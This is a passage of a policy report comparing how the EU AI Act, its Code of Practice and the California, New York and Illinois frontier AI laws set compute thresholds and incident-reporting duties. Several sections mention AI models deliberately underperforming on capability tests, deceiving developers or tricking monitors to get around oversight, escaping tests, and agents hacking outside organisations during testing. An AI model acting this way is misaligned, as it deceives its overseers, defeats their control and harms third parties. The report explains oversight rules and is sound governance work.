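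The thresholds have also fallen behind the leading models. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. By December 2026, leading models were at about 10^27, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, which implies a tenfold increase roughly every 20 months. At that rate, a threshold that once covered only the leading models soon covers many models well behind them.

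### What the total leaves out

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, so a fixed threshold also misses increasingly capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Regulators could lower the threshold, but that would bring in academics and small companies just as chips are becoming cheaper. Heim and Koessler add that a given ability may become less dangerous as society learns to defend itself, which would be a reason to raise the threshold, so it isn't obvious which way to move it.

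*Distillation* trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Suppose the model with 10^12 parameters from the earlier example privately generates 10^12 tokens of text. This takes 2 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter and token. A new model with 50 billion parameters then trains on 10^13 tokens that include this text, which takes another 3 × 10^24. Under the Commission's guidance, the new model's total is 5 × 10^24, half the EU threshold, although it learned from a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The new model will probably be weaker than the larger one but much better than you would expect from its total.

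A company can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each problem, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on this kind of computation, known as inference. *The Closing Window* suggests that monitoring large clusters could partly fill this gap, if dangerous abilities require so much inference that only those clusters could supply it. In the United States, though, the duty to declare large clusters ended when the 2023 order was revoked.

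Reinforcement learning on top of an older base model is harder to classify. Heim and Koessler advised regulators in 2024 to measure only pre-training compute and ignore post-training. They argued that scaling laws described only pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added only about 1% to the total, and that remeasuring every fine-tuned version would be burdensome. The 1% figure is a weaker argument now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler also acknowledged that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

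The EU and California avoided this problem by including post-training, but this makes it harder to predict when a model will cross the threshold. A base model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations becomes a frontier model under California's law once reinforcement learning adds more than 2 × 10^25, which could happen long after the model's first release. And if an operation used for reinforcement learning adds more ability than one used for pre-training, the total will understate what the model can do.

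A company could run thousands of copies of a model on its own research without adding to that model's training compute. The Commission's guidance also excludes from the total exploratory experiments that teach a company's researchers how to train more efficiently, even though these may matter more to the next model than a larger run would. The model itself may still be above the threshold, and SB 53 covers it from the start of training whether or not the company releases it. But regulators can't tell from its training compute whether the company is using it to help build its successor.

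### Other possible triggers

A law could instead select companies by revenue. Revenue appears in audited accounts, and a high threshold protects small firms from the cost of compliance. SB 53 already uses revenue as a second test, reserving some duties for developers that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. But a well-funded company can train a very capable model before it sells anything. Under SB 53, such a company would have to report critical safety incidents but would not have to send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, even though it is the kind of company most likely to use its models only internally.

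Spending on research and development would identify that company, and it would reflect inference and experiments that a training total leaves out. But officials could not tell from it which model to ask about, and companies have some freedom in deciding what to count as research. A limit based on the cost of a single training run is closer to a compute limit. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power, according to a California Assembly analysis. But Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that computation per dollar doubles about every two years on the chips used for AI, so a fixed dollar limit would allow more computation over time.

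Capability tests measure what governments worry about more directly than compute does. A law could apply to any model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon, however little compute it took to train. But capability tests cannot trigger advance notice of training, because there is no model to test yet. They are also expensive, small changes in wording can alter the results, and it is hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. A company that wanted to avoid the law could choose tests unlikely to trigger it, and a model might deliberately underperform. Direct estimates of risk share most of these problems and also require guesses about who might misuse the model and how well society could respond.

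Heim and Koessler also considered *effective compute*, which adjusts training compute for improvements in methods. If a new technique achieves with 10^25 operations what used to take 4 × 10^25, the effective figure is 4 × 10^25. This would account for algorithmic progress directly, but researchers do not agree on which measure of performance to use, and a company would have to reveal some of its technical advances to prove its figure. Heim and Koessler thought effective compute was suitable for companies' internal safety policies but advised regulators against using it for now.

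Some proposals combine a compute threshold with financial tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The compute threshold is low to account for more efficient training, and the financial tests exempt small firms. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objects to the compute test. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that a draft bill by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes, he argued in November that large companies could absorb the costs more easily than their smaller rivals.

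Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer marks the frontier. If prices have fallen as Heim and Koessler expected, a training run of that size now costs perhaps $3.5 million. But the financial tests in Anthropic's published proposal would exempt a start-up that spent only that much and had little revenue. His objection is stronger for companies that earn $500 million from AI products while training models far behind the leaders, and there will be more such companies as the industry grows.

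A more ambitious alternative would drop the single training total. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing by purpose, including research, service to customers and internal inference. They designed the logs to verify an agreed slowdown, but a government could also use them to see when a company was shifting its chips towards internal research. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, and estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. The logs would also be far more sensitive than a single number, and a government would need a simpler test to decide which companies had to keep them.

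### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these criticisms but say they apply to using compute for the wrong purpose. Heim and Koessler would use it only as an initial filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations would then determine what precautions a developer must take. They compare this with American environmental rules, under which a pollutant concentration above a set level triggers a full risk assessment. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly treats thresholds for compute, capability and risk as tools with different functions that cannot replace one another. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also calls compute one of the best available ways to identify models for further scrutiny.

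This defence works better for reporting than for heavier duties. When a filter wrongly includes a harmless model, its developer must still do whatever the law requires. A notice like the one the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in 2024 is a small burden, so a low threshold is reasonable. Anthropic's proposal would also require testing, independent evaluation and a security programme, and would let the government block a model's deployment. Heim and Koessler themselves hold that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, which gives some support to Sacks's complaint about 10^25.

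The filter does more damage when it misses a dangerous model, because the government may never learn there was something to examine. EU law partly addresses this by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But the Commission first has to find out about the model some other way. If a company reached such capabilities with 5 × 10^24 operations and kept the model for its own researchers, neither the EU's threshold nor California's would require it to tell anyone.

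## What must developers tell the European Union?

The EU's AI Act is a statute, so no single official can revoke it, unlike the American order of 2023. Its reporting duties apply to *providers*, the act's word for companies that develop a general-purpose AI model and place it on the EU market, wherever they are based. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers. Their duties began on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026.

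### From the first notice to release

A provider must first report that a model has reached the 10^25 threshold or will reach it. Article 52 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires this notice "without delay", so the two weeks mentioned earlier are the maximum. The provider can use the notice to contest the presumption that its model carries *systemic risk*, a risk of large-scale harm that only the most capable models pose.

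It is less clear whether this duty covers a model that never leaves the company. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, notes that Articles 3(63) and 2(8) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Read literally, this would exempt every model in training. But the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that a provider has to give notice once it knows that a model it is developing is among the most advanced.

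The Commission's reading fits Article 52 better, because a duty to announce that a model *will* meet the threshold would make little sense if nothing counted as a model until release. That reading works less well for a model that the company means to keep for itself. Recital 97, part of the act's preamble, which guides courts but does not bind them, offers some support to each side. It states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, but also that the definition should not cover models used before release solely for research and development.

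Article 53 requires providers to write technical documentation and keep it up to date, with an exemption for some openly released models. An annex lists what the documentation must contain, including the model's architecture, its number of parameters, how the company trained it, where the data came from, and how much compute and energy the training used. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must also include evaluation results and describe any adversarial testing. Developers have stopped publishing much of this information, so officials could learn a good deal from the documentation that outsiders can only estimate, although the AI Office receives it only on request.

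The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary text that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, calls for two further documents. One is a safety framework, in which a company that signs the code explains how it will assess systemic risks, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. The company has four weeks from its Article 52 notice to adopt the framework, then five working days to give the AI Office a copy.

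The other document is a model report, due by the time the model goes on the market. It describes the model, its behavior, the risk assessment and the safeguards, and gives the company's reasons for thinking the remaining risk is acceptable. If the AI Office believes a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report at release and the full one up to 15 working days later. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. A company could therefore give notice before training, then use the model internally for months without having to send the AI Office a model report until release.

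### Which of these texts bind

The Code does not bind companies in the way that the act binds every provider. Article 55(2), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, lets providers of models with systemic risk rely on a code of practice to show that they comply with the act. A company that does not sign the Code must show this some other way. A signatory that misses one of the Code's deadlines has not automatically broken the law, although the AI Office could use the lapse as evidence that it has. The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies either.

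Most of the leading developers have signed. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers the framework, the model reports and the incident deadlines. Meta has not signed.

The Commission encourages companies to sign the code of practice mainly by offering lighter supervision. Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. As a result, the AI Office may look less closely at the companies that have promised most.

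### Reporting a serious incident

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models with systemic risk to "keep track of, document, and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures. Providers report to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article does not specify a deadline in days.

A serious incident, under Article 3(49), is any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that results, "directly or indirectly", in at least one of four kinds of harm:

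- the death of a person or serious harm to a person's health
- "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- "serious harm to property or the environment".

All four are harms that have already happened. The OECD separately defines a "serious AI hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but the act has no equivalent. The word "irreversible" also narrows the duty to report. If a model caused a blackout and engineers restored power the next morning, a provider could argue that the disruption was serious but not irreversible. The duty might then depend on whether the blackout had hurt anyone or damaged anything.

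The definition also doesn't match the duty, because Article 3(49) concerns failures of AI systems, but Article 55 binds providers of models. A model is the trained network, while an AI system is the product that someone builds around it, with an interface, tools and instructions. If a software firm builds a hospital tool on another company's model and the tool's bad advice kills a patient, the system that failed belongs to the software firm. The model's developer could say that the model had worked normally.

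The Code and the Commission's reporting template close this gap. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they cover serious incidents involving a model with systemic risk, even when the model's outputs led to the incident only indirectly. Under the Code, the developer in the hospital example would have to report, but it might depend on the software firm to find out what had happened.

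The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from the point when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
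| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines apply even if a company only reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. After its first report, the company sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. If a company learned on 1 March that its model had wrecked equipment in a power grid, its first report would be due by 3 March and its first update by the end of the month. If it resolved the incident on 1 May, its final report would be due by 30 June.

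Article 3(49) has no equivalent of the five-day category. The theft of model weights is among the events that governments most want to hear about, but it may not kill anyone, disrupt any infrastructure or violate anyone's rights. A lawyer could perhaps call it serious harm to property. If that argument fails, a company outside the Code could argue that the theft was not a serious incident, so it had nothing to report.

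### What goes into the report

In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports. It follows the Code's list of nine items, which act legal sets out. Seven belong in the first report:

- when the incident began and ended
- the harm and who suffered it
- the chain of events that led to it
- the model involved
- the evidence of the model's involvement
- what the company has done or intends to do in response
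- what it recommends that the authorities do.

Developers can submit the other two items later. One is a root cause analysis covering the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The other is any pattern in the company's monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, such as "individual or aggregate data on near misses".

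That last item is the only one that covers near misses, and a company has to report it only after a serious incident. If an agent escaped from a test and did no damage, its developer would have no report to file, and the AI Office would learn of the escape only if a serious incident followed.

Companies report to the best of their knowledge and note anything they do not yet know. They may report similar incidents together if they meet the deadline for the earliest one. They keep the records for at least five years, because evidence about how a model came to behave in a certain way is easy to overwrite. The template has no field to show whether a report is the first, an update or the last.

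The Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but Act legal leaves open whether this will hold in practice. Caution is reasonable because the office that receives the reports also enforces the AI Act. The EU has therefore combined learning and accountability in one system, though Wei and Heim suggest keeping them separate.

Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty, with similar deadlines, for providers of *high-risk systems*, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. These providers report to national market surveillance authorities rather than to the AI Office. They have 15 days in most cases, ten after a death and two after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July 2026. It postponed the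 rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, but did not change the dates for model providers' duties.

### The power to demand answers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to act without waiting for companies to report. Christoph describes three escalating powers. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to evaluate it, if the information is insufficient or if its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, raises an alert about systemic risk. Under Article 93 it can require a provider to reduce a risk or, in the extreme case, withdraw the model from the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, adds that failing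 to answer a request, or answering it inaccurately, may also lead to a fine.

The binding *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) defines access to a model broadly. The European Commission can ask for the source code, the weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's state during a test. It can ask for every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing, so that the company cannot learn which abilities they are testing.

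According to the Commission's explanation of its enforcement powers, the AI Office's first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", and it reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. It had held such dialogues for a year before August 2026. The Commission also announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that it had opened confidential channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other providers' models.

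### The requests of August 2026

The first formal requests went out on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information" and that companies with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

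Accounts differ slightly on which companies received which requests. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the United States, Europe and Asia. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on a Euractiv interview with the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, describes two sets of requests. One asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including the summaries of training content that the act requires them to publish. The other asked selected developers of the most advanced models about security and safety. Both accounts are probably right, with the developers asked about security and safety forming a small group within the more than 30 companies.

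Those harder questions covered how the developers protect their models and the buildings and machines that house them, and how they would prevent theft by people or other AI systems. The Commission also asked what access the developers give outside evaluators, whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received requests, and none had answered by the time it published.

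Christoph argued in May that the AI Office's early choices would show whether it meant to request information as routine supervision or only after a specific failure. The copyright questions look like routine supervision. The security questions are harder to classify, because they came a few weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing.

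### Investigation or information request?

Commissioner Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered, among other things, whether models ran in environments they could not break out of. In Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules" and had sent requests on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. Virkkunen named no companies in the Dublin speech. Both statements appear in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

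The same day, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. By Constantin's account of the story, both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, had not verified this. It is also unclear whether the two companies were among the August recipients or received their requests later. Since they were already supplying documents voluntarily, they sound like the companies Virkkunen said the first round had left out.

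Under the Implementing Regulation, formal proceedings start when the Commission opens them with a view to a possible fine. Before that, Article 5(2) lets the Commission demand information and evaluate models, and a recital uses the phrase "undertake investigations" for this earlier stage. So "information requests" is the accurate name for what Virkkunen has confirmed. "Investigation" is fair if it means that officials are looking into the matter, but wrong if it suggests that the Commission has opened a case against either company, since it has announced none.

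The AI Office can request information from a company without first suspecting a breach of the AI Act. The company may still see the request as the first step towards a fine and have its lawyers write the answer.

### How much the AI Office can see

The regime covers models on sale broadly, but its coverage of other models is uncertain. Constantin reports that lawyers think the research exemption puts testing outside the act, which would exclude the period when the summer's break-ins happened. Virkkunen disagrees. The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports that on 9 October the commissioner considered the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. If the lawyers are right, a company could refuse to answer questions about a model it had not released, and the AI Office would have to win in court to get answers. Providers of models that went on the market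 before 2 August 2025 also have until 2 August 2027 to comply, though this temporary gap matters less as newer models replace the older ones.

The AI Office can receive notice of a model before training starts and the first report of an incident within days. But neither the act nor the Code provides for regular reports on what a company is doing with an unreleased model, so information about that period comes late. The office can request information, but only if it knows what to ask about. Officials would get more detail from a model report, the Article 53 file and a full incident report together than from the initial quarterly notices that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024.

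The AI Office also has strong formal powers to verify what developers tell it. It can test a model with the same access as the company's engineers, and *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations. So far, the only steps the Office has made public are requests for written answers. Until it carries out an evaluation, it will rely mostly on information from the developers themselves, who can be fined if that information is wrong.

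The AI Office needs people who understand the models to use those powers. Before the powers took effect, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández says in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* that most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. McNeil reports that at the end of July the Commission added 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all of them joined the safety unit, it would have about 80 staff. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

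The Scientific Panel supplies some of the missing expertise. Its members include researchers who specialise in evaluating frontier models, and on 9 October the panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and AI that improves itself, according to the European Commission. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert that lets the AI Office demand information or start an evaluation, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains. But most members have full-time university jobs, so they can advise on an evaluation more easily than they can staff one.

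## What must developers tell California, New York and Illinois?

California filled part of the gap that the federal government left when it revoked the 2023 order. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). New York and Illinois have followed with similar laws.

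### Who must report

AGORA's copy of SB 53 defines a *frontier developer* as a company that trains a model above the 10^26 threshold, and a *large frontier developer* as one that also passes the $500 million revenue test. The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation, found in 2025 that five Bay Area companies met both tests: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

Every frontier developer has to report critical safety incidents and, when it releases a model, publish a short transparency report with basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. These duties apply whatever the developer's revenue, although CalMatters, a news site that covers California politics, wrote that the law "only targets companies that make $500 million in annual revenue".

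Large developers have three more duties. Their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must send Cal OES summaries of the risks from internal use. They must also publish a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how the company manages catastrophic risk, including how it protects unreleased weights and how it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company. The company chooses what to promise in the framework but must then comply, and a breach can cost it up to $1 million.

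SB 53 covers a company from the start of training but doesn't require it to tell the state that training has begun. Officials would have to find out from the company's publications or the press. The 2023 order and the EU's Article 52 both called for advance notice.

Most of these duties depend on the definition of *catastrophic risk*. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

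- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, and from lawful activity of the federal government.

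### Critical safety incidents

The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and a person is physically injured or dies as a result
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm
- people lose control of a frontier model, and this kills or physically injures someone
- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

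Developers therefore have to report a theft of weights only if at least one person is hurt as a result. If thieves copied a model in January and used it in June to help poison someone, the developer would have nothing to report until June. Under the EU's Code of Practice, it would have to report the theft within five days.

The law is less clear about how much harm must occur for the second kind of incident, the "materialization" of a catastrophic risk. The natural reading is that the harm must reach the scale in the definition. A cyberattack by an unsupervised model would then not qualify if it caused $300 million in damage and injured nobody. The state could argue that any harm is enough if it comes from a danger that might have killed more than 50 people, but the narrower reading fits the wording better.

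Only the rule on deception can produce a report before anyone suffers harm. It applies only when a model deceives its own developer, so it would not cover an agent that broke into another company's servers without hiding this from its developer. The exception for evaluations is sensible, because developers test models by tempting them to deceive and would otherwise have to consider reporting every time a model did so. But the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit deception, so it would not apply if a model tricked its monitors during a test of its hacking skills. The developer would still have to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. If it decided that the risk was not materially higher, Cal OES would probably never learn of the episode.

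A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as a police force or public safety agency, within 24 hours. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the police can respond faster than Cal OES, and the developer still has 15 days to send Cal OES its report.

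The 24-hour rule gives less warning than it seems to, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose a developer lost control of a model that was about to disable a hospital's equipment. Unless the model had deceived the developer, this would not count as an incident until someone was hurt, so SB 53 would not require the developer to call anyone before then, though a responsible company would call the police anyway.

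In the report, the developer gives the date, explains why the event qualifies, describes it in "a short and plain statement" and states whether it involved internal use. The EU's Code requires much more information, as well as regular updates, while California allows developers to amend a report when they learn more but doesn't require it.

Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days. Their letter, which the committee's analysis quotes, also asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before the state could impose a penalty. The objection about the 15-day deadline is weak because the first report requires few facts.

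### Summaries of the risks from internal use

SB 53 requires developers to send the state only one kind of regular report. Every three months, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its frontier models. The developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it tells Cal OES in writing, and the law does not require Cal OES to approve that schedule.

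The committee thought this duty particularly important because the most serious risks may emerge well before a model's release, when there is no transparency report. But the law does not list what a summary must contain. A company could describe its conclusions in general terms and leave out how many models it was using, how long they worked without supervision or how much of its research they did.

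The duty to summarise "any" assessment covers only those the company has carried out. A large developer's framework must describe how it assesses and manages risks from internal use, but SB 53 sets no minimum for how often or how thoroughly it must assess them. A company that committed in its framework to one assessment a year might have little new to send in the other three quarters.

The trade associations called quarterly reporting unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries. The second concern is reasonable, and the law addresses it by requiring Cal OES to restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to see them.

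### What happens to a report

Developers and members of the public file reports through an online portal listed under the California Cybersecurity Integration Center on the state's website. The portal accepts both incident reports and summaries of internal use, according to the Cal OES page that links to it, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES must review every incident report from a frontier developer. It can choose whether to review reports from the public, so a customer's warning could go unread.

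SB 53's section on incident reports gives Cal OES no power to inspect a company's records or demand further details. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to report an incident. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

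Cal OES or the attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The same provision covers reports from employees, whom the law protects from retaliation. It does not mention the summaries of internal use, so the state has no clear permission to tell the federal government when a company concludes that its internal models are becoming dangerous.

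The public can't obtain any of these documents through a records request, but from 1 January 2027 Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. The law covers so few companies that readers might guess whose model was involved if Cal OES described a single incident in any detail. Removing enough detail to prevent this might leave readers with very little information.

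Cal OES has not published how many reports it has received, so outsiders cannot tell whether the first year produced no reportable incidents, several, or some that companies failed to report. The January report may settle part of this, but it will include only incidents reported to Cal OES.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt to regulate frontier models, SB 1047, would have gone much further. According to the committee's analysis, it would have created a state Board of Frontier Models and required developers to adopt safety protocols before training, including the ability to shut a model down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. According to a summary on LegiPlex, a site that tracks legislation, developers would have needed a yearly independent audit from 2026, and the attorney general could have requested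 the unredacted report.

Both chambers passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing.

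Governor Newsom's objection about size does not explain why he later signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047, the bill he vetoed, and applies its main duties only to companies with high revenues. The two bills differ more in how much they require of the companies they cover.

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to propose a better approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and whistleblower protections, under the principle of "trust but verify". It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking caused cancer and concealed it. It also recommended combining mandatory incident reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, which is roughly what SB 53 does.

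*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains the reasoning behind this principle. Early rules may entrench mistakes, as Anderljung and colleagues also warned, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Company reports are supposed to ease this dilemma by giving lawmakers better evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose them, and public bodies check the companies' claims.

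In July 2025 Wiener expanded SB 53 to follow the experts' recommendations. Late amendments, most of them on 5 September, then removed much of what would have let the state check those claims:

| | Earlier draft | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
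| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it could lead to safety risks | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries for Cal OES |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The last change made the law stricter, but the others narrowed what companies had to do or reduced the penalties for not doing it. The San Francisco Public Press could not establish who had asked for each change. Wiener's office said the changes came from discussions that included the governor's staff, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics. When the paper asked who had proposed particular edits, a spokesperson said the office could not answer.

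Anthropic supported SB 53, arguing in a letter reproduced in the committee's analysis that the bill would formalise what leading companies already did and stop competition from pushing them to disclose less. A legal requirement is useful here because companies can drop a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient. The bill's similarity to existing practice also helps to explain why it passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of AI laws, finds that modest state bills that matched industry practice became law while more demanding ones failed.

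Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is much harsher, calling the result a mere "disclosure of intentions". This is slightly unfair, because a company can be fined for breaking its own framework and must report certain events after they happen. But without audits, the state is unlikely to discover a breach that the company does not report. The experts who led the governor's group were cautious when he signed the bill, writing in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that it "moves us towards" the principles in their report.

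### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act while California was still debating SB 53. The version it passed would have required developers to report incidents that showed an increased risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights or a model's escape, even if nobody had been hurt. Fines for repeated violations could have reached $30 million.

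Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it, largely to match California's language. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful" and judge that the similarity of the two laws matters more.

Illinois then passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 52 votes to 5 in its Senate and 110 to 0 in its House, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes all three laws as using the same core template. They differ mainly in their deadlines and in Illinois's requirement for audits:

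| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois: SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 6 July 2026 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours |
| Independent audits | Not required | Not required | Every year from 1 January 2028 |

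The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's, but its duties on frameworks and audits start in 2028. Developers must report incidents to both the state attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must report it within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use, as the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) explains.

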